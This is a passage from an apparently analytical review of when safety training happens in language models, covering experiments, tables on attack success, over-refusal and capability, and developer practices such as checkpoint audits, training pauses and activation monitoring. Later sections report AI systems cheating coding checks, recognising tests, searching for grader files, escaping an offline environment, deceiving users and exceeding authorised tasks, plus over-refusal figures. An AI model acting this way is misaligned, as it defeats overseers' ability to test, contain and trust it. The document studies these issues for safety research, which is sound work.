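The most important difference is probably the material. Rewritten web pages contain history, science and everyday facts in clear prose, so training on more of them may teach a model more. Documents about AI systems facing moral choices teach little that helps with school science. They also made up only about 1% of the text and were added to the ordinary tokens, so they could do little to help or to displace other text.

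The baselines also differ. Sam and colleagues compared an early start with a long period of training on a restricted set of pages, which could hold a model back, while Tice and colleagues compared it with training on ordinary text selected to produce high benchmark scores. An early start with the same effect on the model can therefore look good in the first comparison and bad in the second.

Only GSM8K and PIQA appear in both studies, and on both benchmarks the early start did better in the smaller models and worse in the larger ones. The choice of benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the difference, although the studies also posed the questions differently.

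Chance could explain the rest. Both comparisons use single runs and average scores across seven benchmarks, and in each, one or two benchmarks account for most of the gap. The results are compatible with no true effect, or with a gain or loss of a point or two.

The difference in compute and delay is much clearer. A developer who adds documents in the final billion tokens needs roughly 40 processor-hours of additional training and can try a new mixture the same day. Changing documents that appear throughout pretraining means repeating nearly the whole run.

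## Experiments that continue into later training

Losing some capability to make a model safer early in training is worthwhile only if the safety lasts through the rest of training and adding the same safety at the end would have lowered capability more. Several experiments from 2026 test whether early safety lasts. Older and newer studies of post-training measure how much capability a model loses when safety is added at the end.

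### OpenAI's test of the aligned documents

Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices in models that had little reasoning training. OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents in a model closer to a commercial one.

The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well, and another on the same number of documents in which AI systems behave badly. The third was trained on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. The researchers left safety material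 out of this later training so that it wouldn't obscure the effects of the documents.

The finished models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. This is encouraging, but OpenAI says only that the scores are what it would expect from models of this size. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about three points if the model answers each question once. The test could easily miss a two-point loss like the one Tice and colleagues measured after adding their documents late.

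The effect on alignment depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, the model trained on good examples scored highest of the three and the one trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher. On questions from an AI safety textbook, the gaps were smaller still.

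Results were less consistent across seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. On five of the seven, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples did about equally well. The model trained on good examples behaved better in the blackmail test, while the one trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may help whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

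In the remaining tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks were programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average alignment scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

The documents' effect therefore seems to have been more narrow than short-lived. Multiple-choice scores stayed level or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, both in the model trained on good examples and in the one without documents, so the gap between them lasted. But the documents had little effect on other kinds of test, where reinforcement learning usually improved alignment more than they did.

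The researchers tried one set of documents at one point in training, and they note that 340 million tokens may be too few or that starting earlier might work better. In this experiment, training on the documents caused no measurable loss of capability but barely improved safety in realistic use.

### Safety mid-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had much better results with a different kind of material. They argue that recognising a harmful request takes the same skills as solving an ordinary problem. In both cases, a model has to work out what the user wants, recall the relevant facts and think about the consequences of an answer.

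The researchers collected 185,000 prompts, some harmful requests and others ordinary tasks. For each one, the base model wrote a short document setting out the goal, the facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A larger model discarded poor examples, and the base model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

This cut the average attack success rate for the base model Qwen3-8B from 25.4% to 4.9%. Its utility, an average over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, utility almost doubled, from 29.8% to 58.6%.

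Most of the rise in utility could come from the models learning how to present an answer, as with the TriviaQA scores in Sam and colleagues' experiment. By default, only a quarter of the prompts were unsafe. The rest covered general tasks, and the reasoning examples used the chat format in which an assistant gives its answers. The rise is therefore not enough to conclude that safety training made the models more capable.

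A better comparison gives both models the same fine-tuning afterwards. Zhao and colleagues did this with about 10,000 examples whose reasoning came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table averages results over three versions of the data, which contained only safety examples, only general examples, or equal numbers of both.

| Base model | Attack success without mid-training | Attack success with it | Utility without mid-training | Utility with it |
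|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.8% | 11.9% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.2% | 9.4% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% | 6.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

For the 8B model, the utility gain shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.2, while attack success still falls by nearly half. Each utility average covers about 2,100 questions, so its standard error is about one point. Only the 4B model's gain is clearly larger than this error.

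Even here the models differ in more than one way, because one trained on 200 million extra tokens, many of them from general tasks. A stricter baseline would train on the same number of tokens, with ordinary prompts in place of the unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues made such a model from Qwen3-4B but tested it before fine-tuning. Its attack success rate stayed high, so the unsafe prompts were responsible for the safety gain. A model trained only on unsafe prompts had an attack success rate of zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and utility fell.

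The safety gained in mid-training also largely lasted through later training. After each mid-trained model was fine-tuned on general examples it had written itself, attack success rose from 4.9% to 5.1% in the 8B model, from 6.6% to 7.6% in the 4B model and from 8.4% to 11.2% in the smallest. In a separate test, 4B models received reinforcement learning on general prompts, with no reward for safety. Their final safety scores were lower than those of models whose reinforcement learning included safety, by 1.4 points with safety mid-training and by 13.2 points without it.

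Two other early methods did much worse in the same test. The researchers mid-trained models on material from *Safety Pretraining* and on Tice and colleagues' documents. When half of the later fine-tuning examples concerned safety, the 8B models had attack success rates of 5.0% and 4.6%. When all the examples were general, the rates were 15.9% and 18.0%, not far below the 20.4% of a model that had no early safety material and learned from Sonnet's general examples. The test is rather unfair to Tice and colleagues' documents, which were never meant to teach refusal.

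Zhao and colleagues' method had an advantage in these tests because the fine-tuning examples followed the same pattern of reasoning as the mid-training, so the models kept practising it even on ordinary questions. When Sonnet wrote the examples instead, the 8B model's attack success rate averaged 6.7% rather than 3.9%. Examples that follow a different pattern might weaken safety more.

### Safety training in agents

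Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied whether safety lasts in models that use tools to act for a user. The 144 simulated tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent finds out the right dose instead of guessing. Language models gave each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

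Plaut gave four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters preference training for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. To measure how much of the safety lasted, he compared three safety scores:

persistence = (safety first, then helpfulness − helpfulness only) ÷ (safety only − helpfulness only).

Suppose a model scores 2.5 for safety after safety training alone and 1.0 after helpfulness training alone. If it scores 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 84%, which was also the average in the experiment. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

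Models that trained on safety first kept the safety benefit, but they also ended up less helpful than models that trained only on helpfulness. Across all the training schedules, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (r ≈ −0.88, R² = 0.77). Training on both at once gave a result on the same trend line.

GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures, so better behaviour is possible. An agent can also do well on both by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. Plaut leaves open whether his models failed to learn this because of the method, the amount of data or a real conflict between the two aims. He also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make safety look more durable than it is.

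Both stages of this experiment are part of post-training, so it shows only that the order of training can matter. It measures how well agents complete tasks and doesn't test for lost knowledge. The −0.88 describes differences between training schedules, but a developer choosing among seeds would need the correlation between runs.

### When later training removes safety

Safety can also decline quickly in later training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with reasoning models that other groups had made from it. The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions. The rate was 60.4% for s1.1-32B and 29.5% for LIMO, both of which had been fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. This training had raised their GPQA scores by 18 and 9 points, respectively.

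The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results may come from how much the later training changes the way a model answers. Their fine-tuning kept the pattern of reasoning that the models had learned with safety in mind. Plaut used the same kind of task and training method in both stages. The training behind s1.1 taught an assistant to reason at length before answering, and the habit of refusing may not have carried over to the new format. This explanation would also fit OpenAI's finding that the documents mattered mainly in tests that resembled them, but no experiment has varied only the format.

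The explanation applies more to behaviour than to knowledge, because harmless fine-tuning undid most of the filter's benefit in *No Safe Dose* but none of it in *Deep Ignorance*.

### The alignment tax of adding safety last

Researchers have been measuring the capability lost in post-training since they trained the first assistants with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French to English. They called this an alignment tax. Continuing to train on pretraining text during RLHF greatly reduced the losses, and people liked the answers just as much.

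*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) confirmed the tax and compared ways of reducing it. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. Both studies concern training for helpfulness as well as safety, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training. But they suggest that much of the tax was ordinary forgetting, which a developer can limit without moving safety training earlier.

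The losses in reasoning models can be much larger. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets: DirectRefusal, which follows each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, the second from a difficult contest for school students.

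| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning average by 31 points, to below its level before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by seven points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points without making the model any safer.

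DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking after a sentence or two, since it seems unlikely that a thousand refusals destroyed so much mathematical knowledge. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that safety examples do damage when their style differs from the model's own, so they had the model restate each example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original wording whenever the new version was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

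For the smaller s1.1-7B, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded examples, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for the original wording and 38.3% before any safety training. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognize what was harmful and needed only a little training to act on it.

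Some of Xie and colleagues' reasoning scores are too low to measure knowledge. After training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. The researchers allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Failing to answer is a defect in an assistant, but it is probably easier to repair than lost knowledge.

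### STAR-1 and later results

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a far smaller loss of capability from training on another set of 1,000 examples. They began with about 530,000 harmful requests and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then worked through each request using a written safety policy. The researchers kept only the results that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, relevance and accuracy, then chose a balanced set of 1,000.

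They trained five smaller models that DeepSeek had made by teaching existing models to imitate R1. The share of safe answers rose by an average of 40.0 percentage points, while average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Accuracy fell most in the 7B model, by 3.0 points, but rose by 1.3 points in the 32B model. The 32B result suggests that a loss isn't inevitable, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that inevitably follows from safety training.

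Other groups found larger losses with the same data. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, its reasoning accuracy fell by 17.1 points. Like Huang and colleagues, they used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues did, so each update changed the weights more. The original model also matters, because STAR-1's reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, and models that had learned to imitate R1 would already have reasoned in a similar style. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on choices that have little to do with safety and that a developer can adjust at the end of training.

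Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to remove the tax with a change to reinforcement learning. At each update, they calculate a safety gradient, g_s, and a reasoning gradient, g_r, which show how to change the weights to improve each skill. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

g_s − (g_s · g_r ÷ |g_r|²) g_r.

This removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. It resembles the case in Young's theory where a model becomes safer by changing in a direction at right angles to capability, and so without losing any. The protection is exact only for very small updates.

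The average safety score of a 7B model trained this way rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Its general average, which covers mathematics, programming and knowledge, fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, although its score on one programming test fell by six points. A 14B model's general average rose by half a point. On the same tests, STAR-1 lowered the 7B model's average by 4.0 points and the 14B model's by 4.7.

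But Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks along with the safety data. In their theory, they measure the tax against a model that receives only the reasoning updates, while these results compare the trained model with the one they started from. The reasoning training could have hidden a loss, as could the general tasks in Zhao and colleagues' mid-training.

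### The effect on harmless requests

Late safety training can greatly increase over-refusal even when the model keeps its reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues tested 7B models on three sets of harmless requests, some of which look dangerous.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
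| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The safety scores reported with SAVeR²'s small loss of capability match those of the version without harmless examples, which refuses almost half of the harmless requests. The 64.8% general average therefore doesn't appear to describe the version with harmless examples, which a developer would probably prefer to release.

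Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with STAR-1. After they added as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, two models answered 78.1% of borderline harmless requests, up from 68.9%. The share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. For a developer who adds safety training last, over-refusal may now be a bigger problem than lost reasoning ability.

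Late training has the advantage of being quick to repeat. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors, and training an 8B model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight less powerful ones.

### Early and late methods compared

The table gives values without and with each method. Capability is an average benchmark score, and each study used its own set of benchmarks.

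| Method | Model | Safety result | Capability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | | | | |
| Sam and colleagues, safety material from the start | 1.7B | Depends on decoding method | 36.1% → 37.2% | Safe pages only |
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents throughout | 6.9B | Misaligned choices 34.9% → 13.2% | 49% → 45% | Same post-training, no documents |
| OpenAI, aligned documents | o4-mini size | No significant difference as agents | No significant difference | Same reasoning training, no documents |
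| Zhao and colleagues, mid-training | Qwen3-8B | Attack success 12.6% → 6.7% | 77.8% → 78.0% | Same fine-tuning, no mid-training |
| Zhao and colleagues, reasoning data in mid-training | Qwen3-4B | Attack success 22.8% → 7.5% | 68.1% → 74.7% | Standard fine-tuning |
| **Late** | | | | |
| Zhao and colleagues, same data in fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | Attack success 22.8% → 22.8% | 68.1% → 68.9% | Standard fine-tuning |
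| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4% → 32.5% | Model before safety training |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4% → 56.3% | Model before safety training |
| Wang and colleagues, STAR-1 | Five R1-trained models | Safe answers up 40.0 points | Down 1.1 points | Models before safety training |
| Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | Safe answers 38.3% → 98.4% | 57.8% → 40.7% | Model before safety training |
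| Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 reworded | s1.1-7B | Safe answers 38.3% → 98.1% | 57.8% → 44.1% | Model before safety training |
| Sun and colleagues, STAR-1 | R1-trained 7B | Safety score 44.0% → 82.8% | 65.5% → 61.5% | Model before safety training |
| Sun and colleagues, SAVeR² | R1-trained 7B | Safety score 44.0% → 92.8% | 65.5% → 64.8% | Model before safety training |

Rows can be compared directly only if they come from the same study and use the same model and baseline. In Huang and colleagues' two rows, SafeChain preserves more reasoning than DirectRefusal but provides less safety. In Xie and colleagues' rows, rewording STAR-1 preserves a few more points of reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' rows, SAVeR² does better than STAR-1 on both measures.

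Comparing the early and late groups would be misleading because their baselines differ. Most of the early rows compare two models after the same later training, which may have included safety examples. Most of the late rows compare a model with itself before any safety training, when it still answered many harmful requests. Late methods therefore have more room to improve safety, so their larger gains don't show that they work better.

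The two Qwen3-4B rows are the only early and late results that share a model, a baseline and the same data. The data worked far better in mid-training than in fine-tuning. But both versions started from the same base model and had no general training in between, so neither received the data earlier. The difference must come from the training procedure. In mid-training, for example, the model learned to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which fine-tuning often leaves out. A test of timing would need the same procedure for both models and a long block of general training between the early and late points.

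## Developers' records: screening models during training

AI companies rarely train a second version of a model just to find out what they lost by making a safety choice. Their technical reports, announcements and system cards (safety documents published with a model) describe delays, extra compute and, in one case, a shelved release. The records below show which checks developers use, at what stage, and what happens when a model fails. They don't measure lost capability, because none compares a model with one that had the same training without the safety measure.

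### Filtering in Beam and Llama 2

The AI company Reflection describes its safety work at each stage of training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and anyone can download its weights.

Before pretraining, Reflection removed duplicate passages, which makes a model less likely to memorise them. It also filtered out "not safe for work" material and removed or redacted sensitive personal data. It plans to add filters for specific harms, so Beam apparently had no filter aimed at weapons, unlike the models in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filtering experiment.

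Beam can answer many questions close to the subjects those filters target. It scored 61% on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. According to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a score of 31% beats the median expert's. All 13 open models that Reflection tested scored at least 48%. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as limited, which means, among other things, that it adds no material threat compared with similar open models. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter biology as long as its competitors don't.

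Reflection already has a method that could measure the cost of a filter. Before changing its pretraining recipe or data, it tries the change on a series of small models and compares them with a baseline series. It then calculates

compute efficiency = compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss ÷ compute actually used.

If models trained on filtered text need 100 units of compute to reach a loss that the baseline would reach with 90, the efficiency is 0.9, and the filter has wasted a tenth of the compute. Reflection treats changes of 5% or less as noise, so it would miss a small drop in efficiency. Reflection gives no efficiency figure in its description of the safety filters.

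Reflection found that a widely used set of rules for discarding low-quality web pages would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the science, code and mathematics pages it had selected for training, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. It kept them by using a separate filter for each subject. This result suggests that the effect of safety filtering on the final model is worth measuring, because a safety filter designed for everyday prose might also wrongly discard technical text.

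Meta reported in its 2023 Llama 2 paper that it had filtered the models' training data very little. It excluded sites with a lot of personal information but left harmful text in, partly so that people could use the models for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Meta also worried that heavy filtering could accidentally remove text about some groups of people, and it expected a model that had seen harmful text to need fewer examples in later safety training. Li and colleagues' experiments with 4chan text fit that expectation. The argument is much weaker for text about weapons, since a developer may not want the model to have that knowledge at all.

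### Beam's separate safety teacher

Reflection did most of Beam's safety training late. It made two specialists, which it calls teachers, from the same base model. The agentic teacher learned to write code, solve mathematics problems and use tools. The alignment teacher learned to follow instructions, admit ignorance, hold useful conversations and respond safely to harmful requests.

Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's supervised fine-tuning data. Reflection collected them in rounds, each time training a model, searching for prompts that made the model help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and adding those prompts to the next round's data. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a 5% weight, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

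Reflection then trained a third model, the student, to combine the two. The student first imitated examples from both teachers. It then wrote its own answers, and training used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to move its next-token probabilities towards those of one teacher. The alignment teacher supervised all safety prompts, and the agentic teacher supervised mathematics and code. For some other tasks, such as following instructions, the training procedure picked a teacher at random.

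Reflection reports the relative change in safety scores between stages. The first two rows below were calculated backwards from Beam's final scores, assuming that each change is relative to the previous stage.

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after supervised fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
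| Beam after merging | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and merging reversed most of both changes. A developer who chose between teachers by their refusal rates would have overestimated how safe the final model was and how often it refused harmless requests.

Model size also affected over-refusal. In an early version of the recipe, Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the score on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Experiments on small models may therefore exaggerate how many harmless requests a large model would refuse after the same safety training.

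The merged model kept nearly all of the agentic teacher's skill. Across ten benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science, the agentic teacher averaged 64.0 and the merged model 65.0. The largest drop was 3.2 points and the largest gain was 4.9, both on coding tests. These results are encouraging, but the merged model also had training that the agentic teacher lacked, including conversation and long documents, which could have hidden a loss caused by safety training. A better control would be a second model merged the same way but without the safety tasks.

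Reflection also checked whether the student behaved like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looked. It put hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations and found no significant loss of reasoning. But the models sometimes did not respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment teacher. Safe behaviour learned in conversation might likewise be weaker when Beam works on code. That would fit OpenAI's finding that documents about well-behaved AI had little effect on agents.

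### Forecasting from a checkpoint

Reflection also studied how well the model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicts its behaviour after reinforcement learning. The earlier behaviour was a useful guide, but some behaviours became much more or less common later. Reflection made better forecasts by also measuring whether the reward favoured each behaviour.

Its method borrows an equation from population genetics. Let π be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and g the number of standard deviations by which those answers score above the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, log[π ÷ (1 − π)], then change at a rate of approximately

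2c × g × π(1 − π),

where c is a constant that Reflection estimated from one completed run. The behaviour spreads if g is positive and declines if g is negative. If g is zero, it stays as common as it was.

A related equation forecasts how much each part of the reward will improve. Across 318 post-training runs, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the model's best score in several attempts. Reflection used such forecasts to find unwanted habits that training would strengthen, such as unnecessary formatting, and changed its filters and rewards to prevent them.

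For a developer selecting on safety, the later reward therefore matters as well as the early score. Two checkpoints could show the same amount of deception, but if they were then trained on different reward functions, it could grow in one and fade in the other. The forecast would also miss rare behaviours, because Reflection measures π and g from a few dozen groups of answers. Forty groups of eight answers, for example, would have only a 3% chance of containing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers, and some of the most serious kinds of misalignment could be that rare.

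Reflection's 318 runs could help answer the question that the selection experiments left open. With that many runs, a correlation between early safety and final capability would have a margin of error of about ±0.11. The runs differ in recipe as well as seed, and all are post-training runs, so the result might not apply to pretraining. But the analysis would need no new training if Reflection kept the necessary scores and checkpoints.

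### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing models for safety throughout post-training. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model into an assistant and audits it for misalignment at several points. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to a checkpoint from before the problem, changes the training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and repeats this process if another warning sign appears.

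The proposal assumes that developers can detect misalignment even if they can't reliably prevent it. It recommends about half a dozen largely independent tests, including examining the model's internal activations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. A misaligned model would have to pass all of them to avoid detection. The essay argues that this would be extremely hard for a roughly human-level system, because it would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its activations, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones.

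Anthropic acknowledges that each repetition selects slightly for models that evade the tests. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent and varied tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three tests, even a handful of repetitions could fail. These are guesses, and they depend on how common misalignment is to begin with. The developer also has to find the cause of a warning, because otherwise the next version may still have the problem without showing the symptom.

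The essay gives one example from practice. Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found that they sometimes cheated on coding tasks by satisfying the automatic checks without solving the problem. It adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly fixed this. Tests on intermediate versions can therefore change a commercial model's training, but the example doesn't show how the adjustment affected coding ability, because it includes no version that kept the original fine-tuning throughout.

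Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes extra compute and time. According to the essay, a developer may have to discard much of an expensive fine-tuning run, though it would still have the base model. That would have been a modest loss for Olmo 3, whose post-training was short, but it could be much larger for Beam. Reflection used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Repeating all the reinforcement learning would take at least 1.7 times as much processor time as repeating the pretraining.

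Reflection trains separate teachers, which could reduce how much training it has to repeat when tests find a fault. If the fault were in the alignment teacher, the company could retrain that teacher and merge again without repeating the agentic teacher's training. A fault that came from learning to complete long tasks would still require changing the agentic teacher.

All such tests become less reliable if models notice them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on metagaming, in which a model recognises a test and adapts its behaviour, during both training and evaluation. In a related case, Beam searched its environment during a DNA design test for files that looked like graders or expected answers, but found nothing that helped. A developer who used such a test to choose between checkpoints might favour the one that was better at searching for the answers.

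### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so because OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and because early tests suggested that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities under OpenAI's own rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and ran smaller-scale training to gather evidence of alignment before starting the large run. This is a form of early selection in which a developer uses small runs to decide whether to go ahead with a large one.

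OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates, much as the probes described earlier do, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. In Beam's main reinforcement learning run, generating answers took about 80% of the job's resources. If OpenAI's runs are similar, full monitoring would add about 16% to a run's total compute. OpenAI also acknowledged that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. These figures don't show whether the models it eventually trained were weaker.

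On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, far longer than the 30 minutes in its August policy. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

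The two pauses interrupted training but did not necessarily discard any of it. If a developer resumes from the last checkpoint with the same data, the model should finish later but be about as capable as it would have been without the pause. The model would be weaker if the developer kept the original release date and cut the remaining training, or if the new restrictions prevented some useful kinds of training. For example, an agent that trains without internet access may learn less about using websites.

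### Safety cases for training runs

Eight days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration because new and unexpected behaviour can appear each time models become more capable.

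The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical measures. Developers would check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit those flaws, and track whether models recognise tests, with set thresholds for blocking a run. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training wouldn't teach it to hide bad intentions there.

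*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's approval process for training runs. After a team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI said it was already implementing these measures internally.

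Giving every reviewer a veto makes a dangerous run less likely to continue but stops more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly blocks 5% of sound runs and wrongly approves 30% of dangerous ones. If they judged independently, together they would block 14% of the sound runs and approve only 3% of the dangerous ones. In practice they read the same documents and would probably make many of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

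The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not help a developer choose between pretraining runs. Under one guideline, though, researchers would investigate the cause of a serious incident with ablation experiments, which repeat part of the training with one element changed. If OpenAI also tested capability in those runs and published the scores, outsiders could get the kind of evidence that is now missing about how removing the cause of misbehaviour affects a model's skills.

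### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. This decision was separate from the training pause, and the chatbot incident involved a different model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

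Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". In one example, Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The conflict is plausible because an agent that never stops to ask permission will finish more tasks and overstep more often. Plaut found a similar trade-off between helpfulness and safety in much smaller agents. But comparing two successive models can't show how strong the conflict is or whether better training could avoid it.

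It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes a cancellation, while Mint says the company is working on safety before releasing Astra or later models. If an improved version comes out, OpenAI mainly loses time. If it keeps the base model and repeats only the post-training, it also avoids spending compute on pretraining again. In the meantime, users go without whatever GPT-6.1 Astra could do that GPT-6 Astra can't, but that loss may be temporary, since a safe model made from the same base might be just as capable.

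The decision came after OpenAI had spent the compute on training. Testing an earlier checkpoint could have saved some of it, but only if the deceptive behaviour was already visible then.

### Developments since October

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discusses resuming frontier training. OpenAI published it on 23 October, about four weeks after announcing the wider pause. The company had built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to search for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

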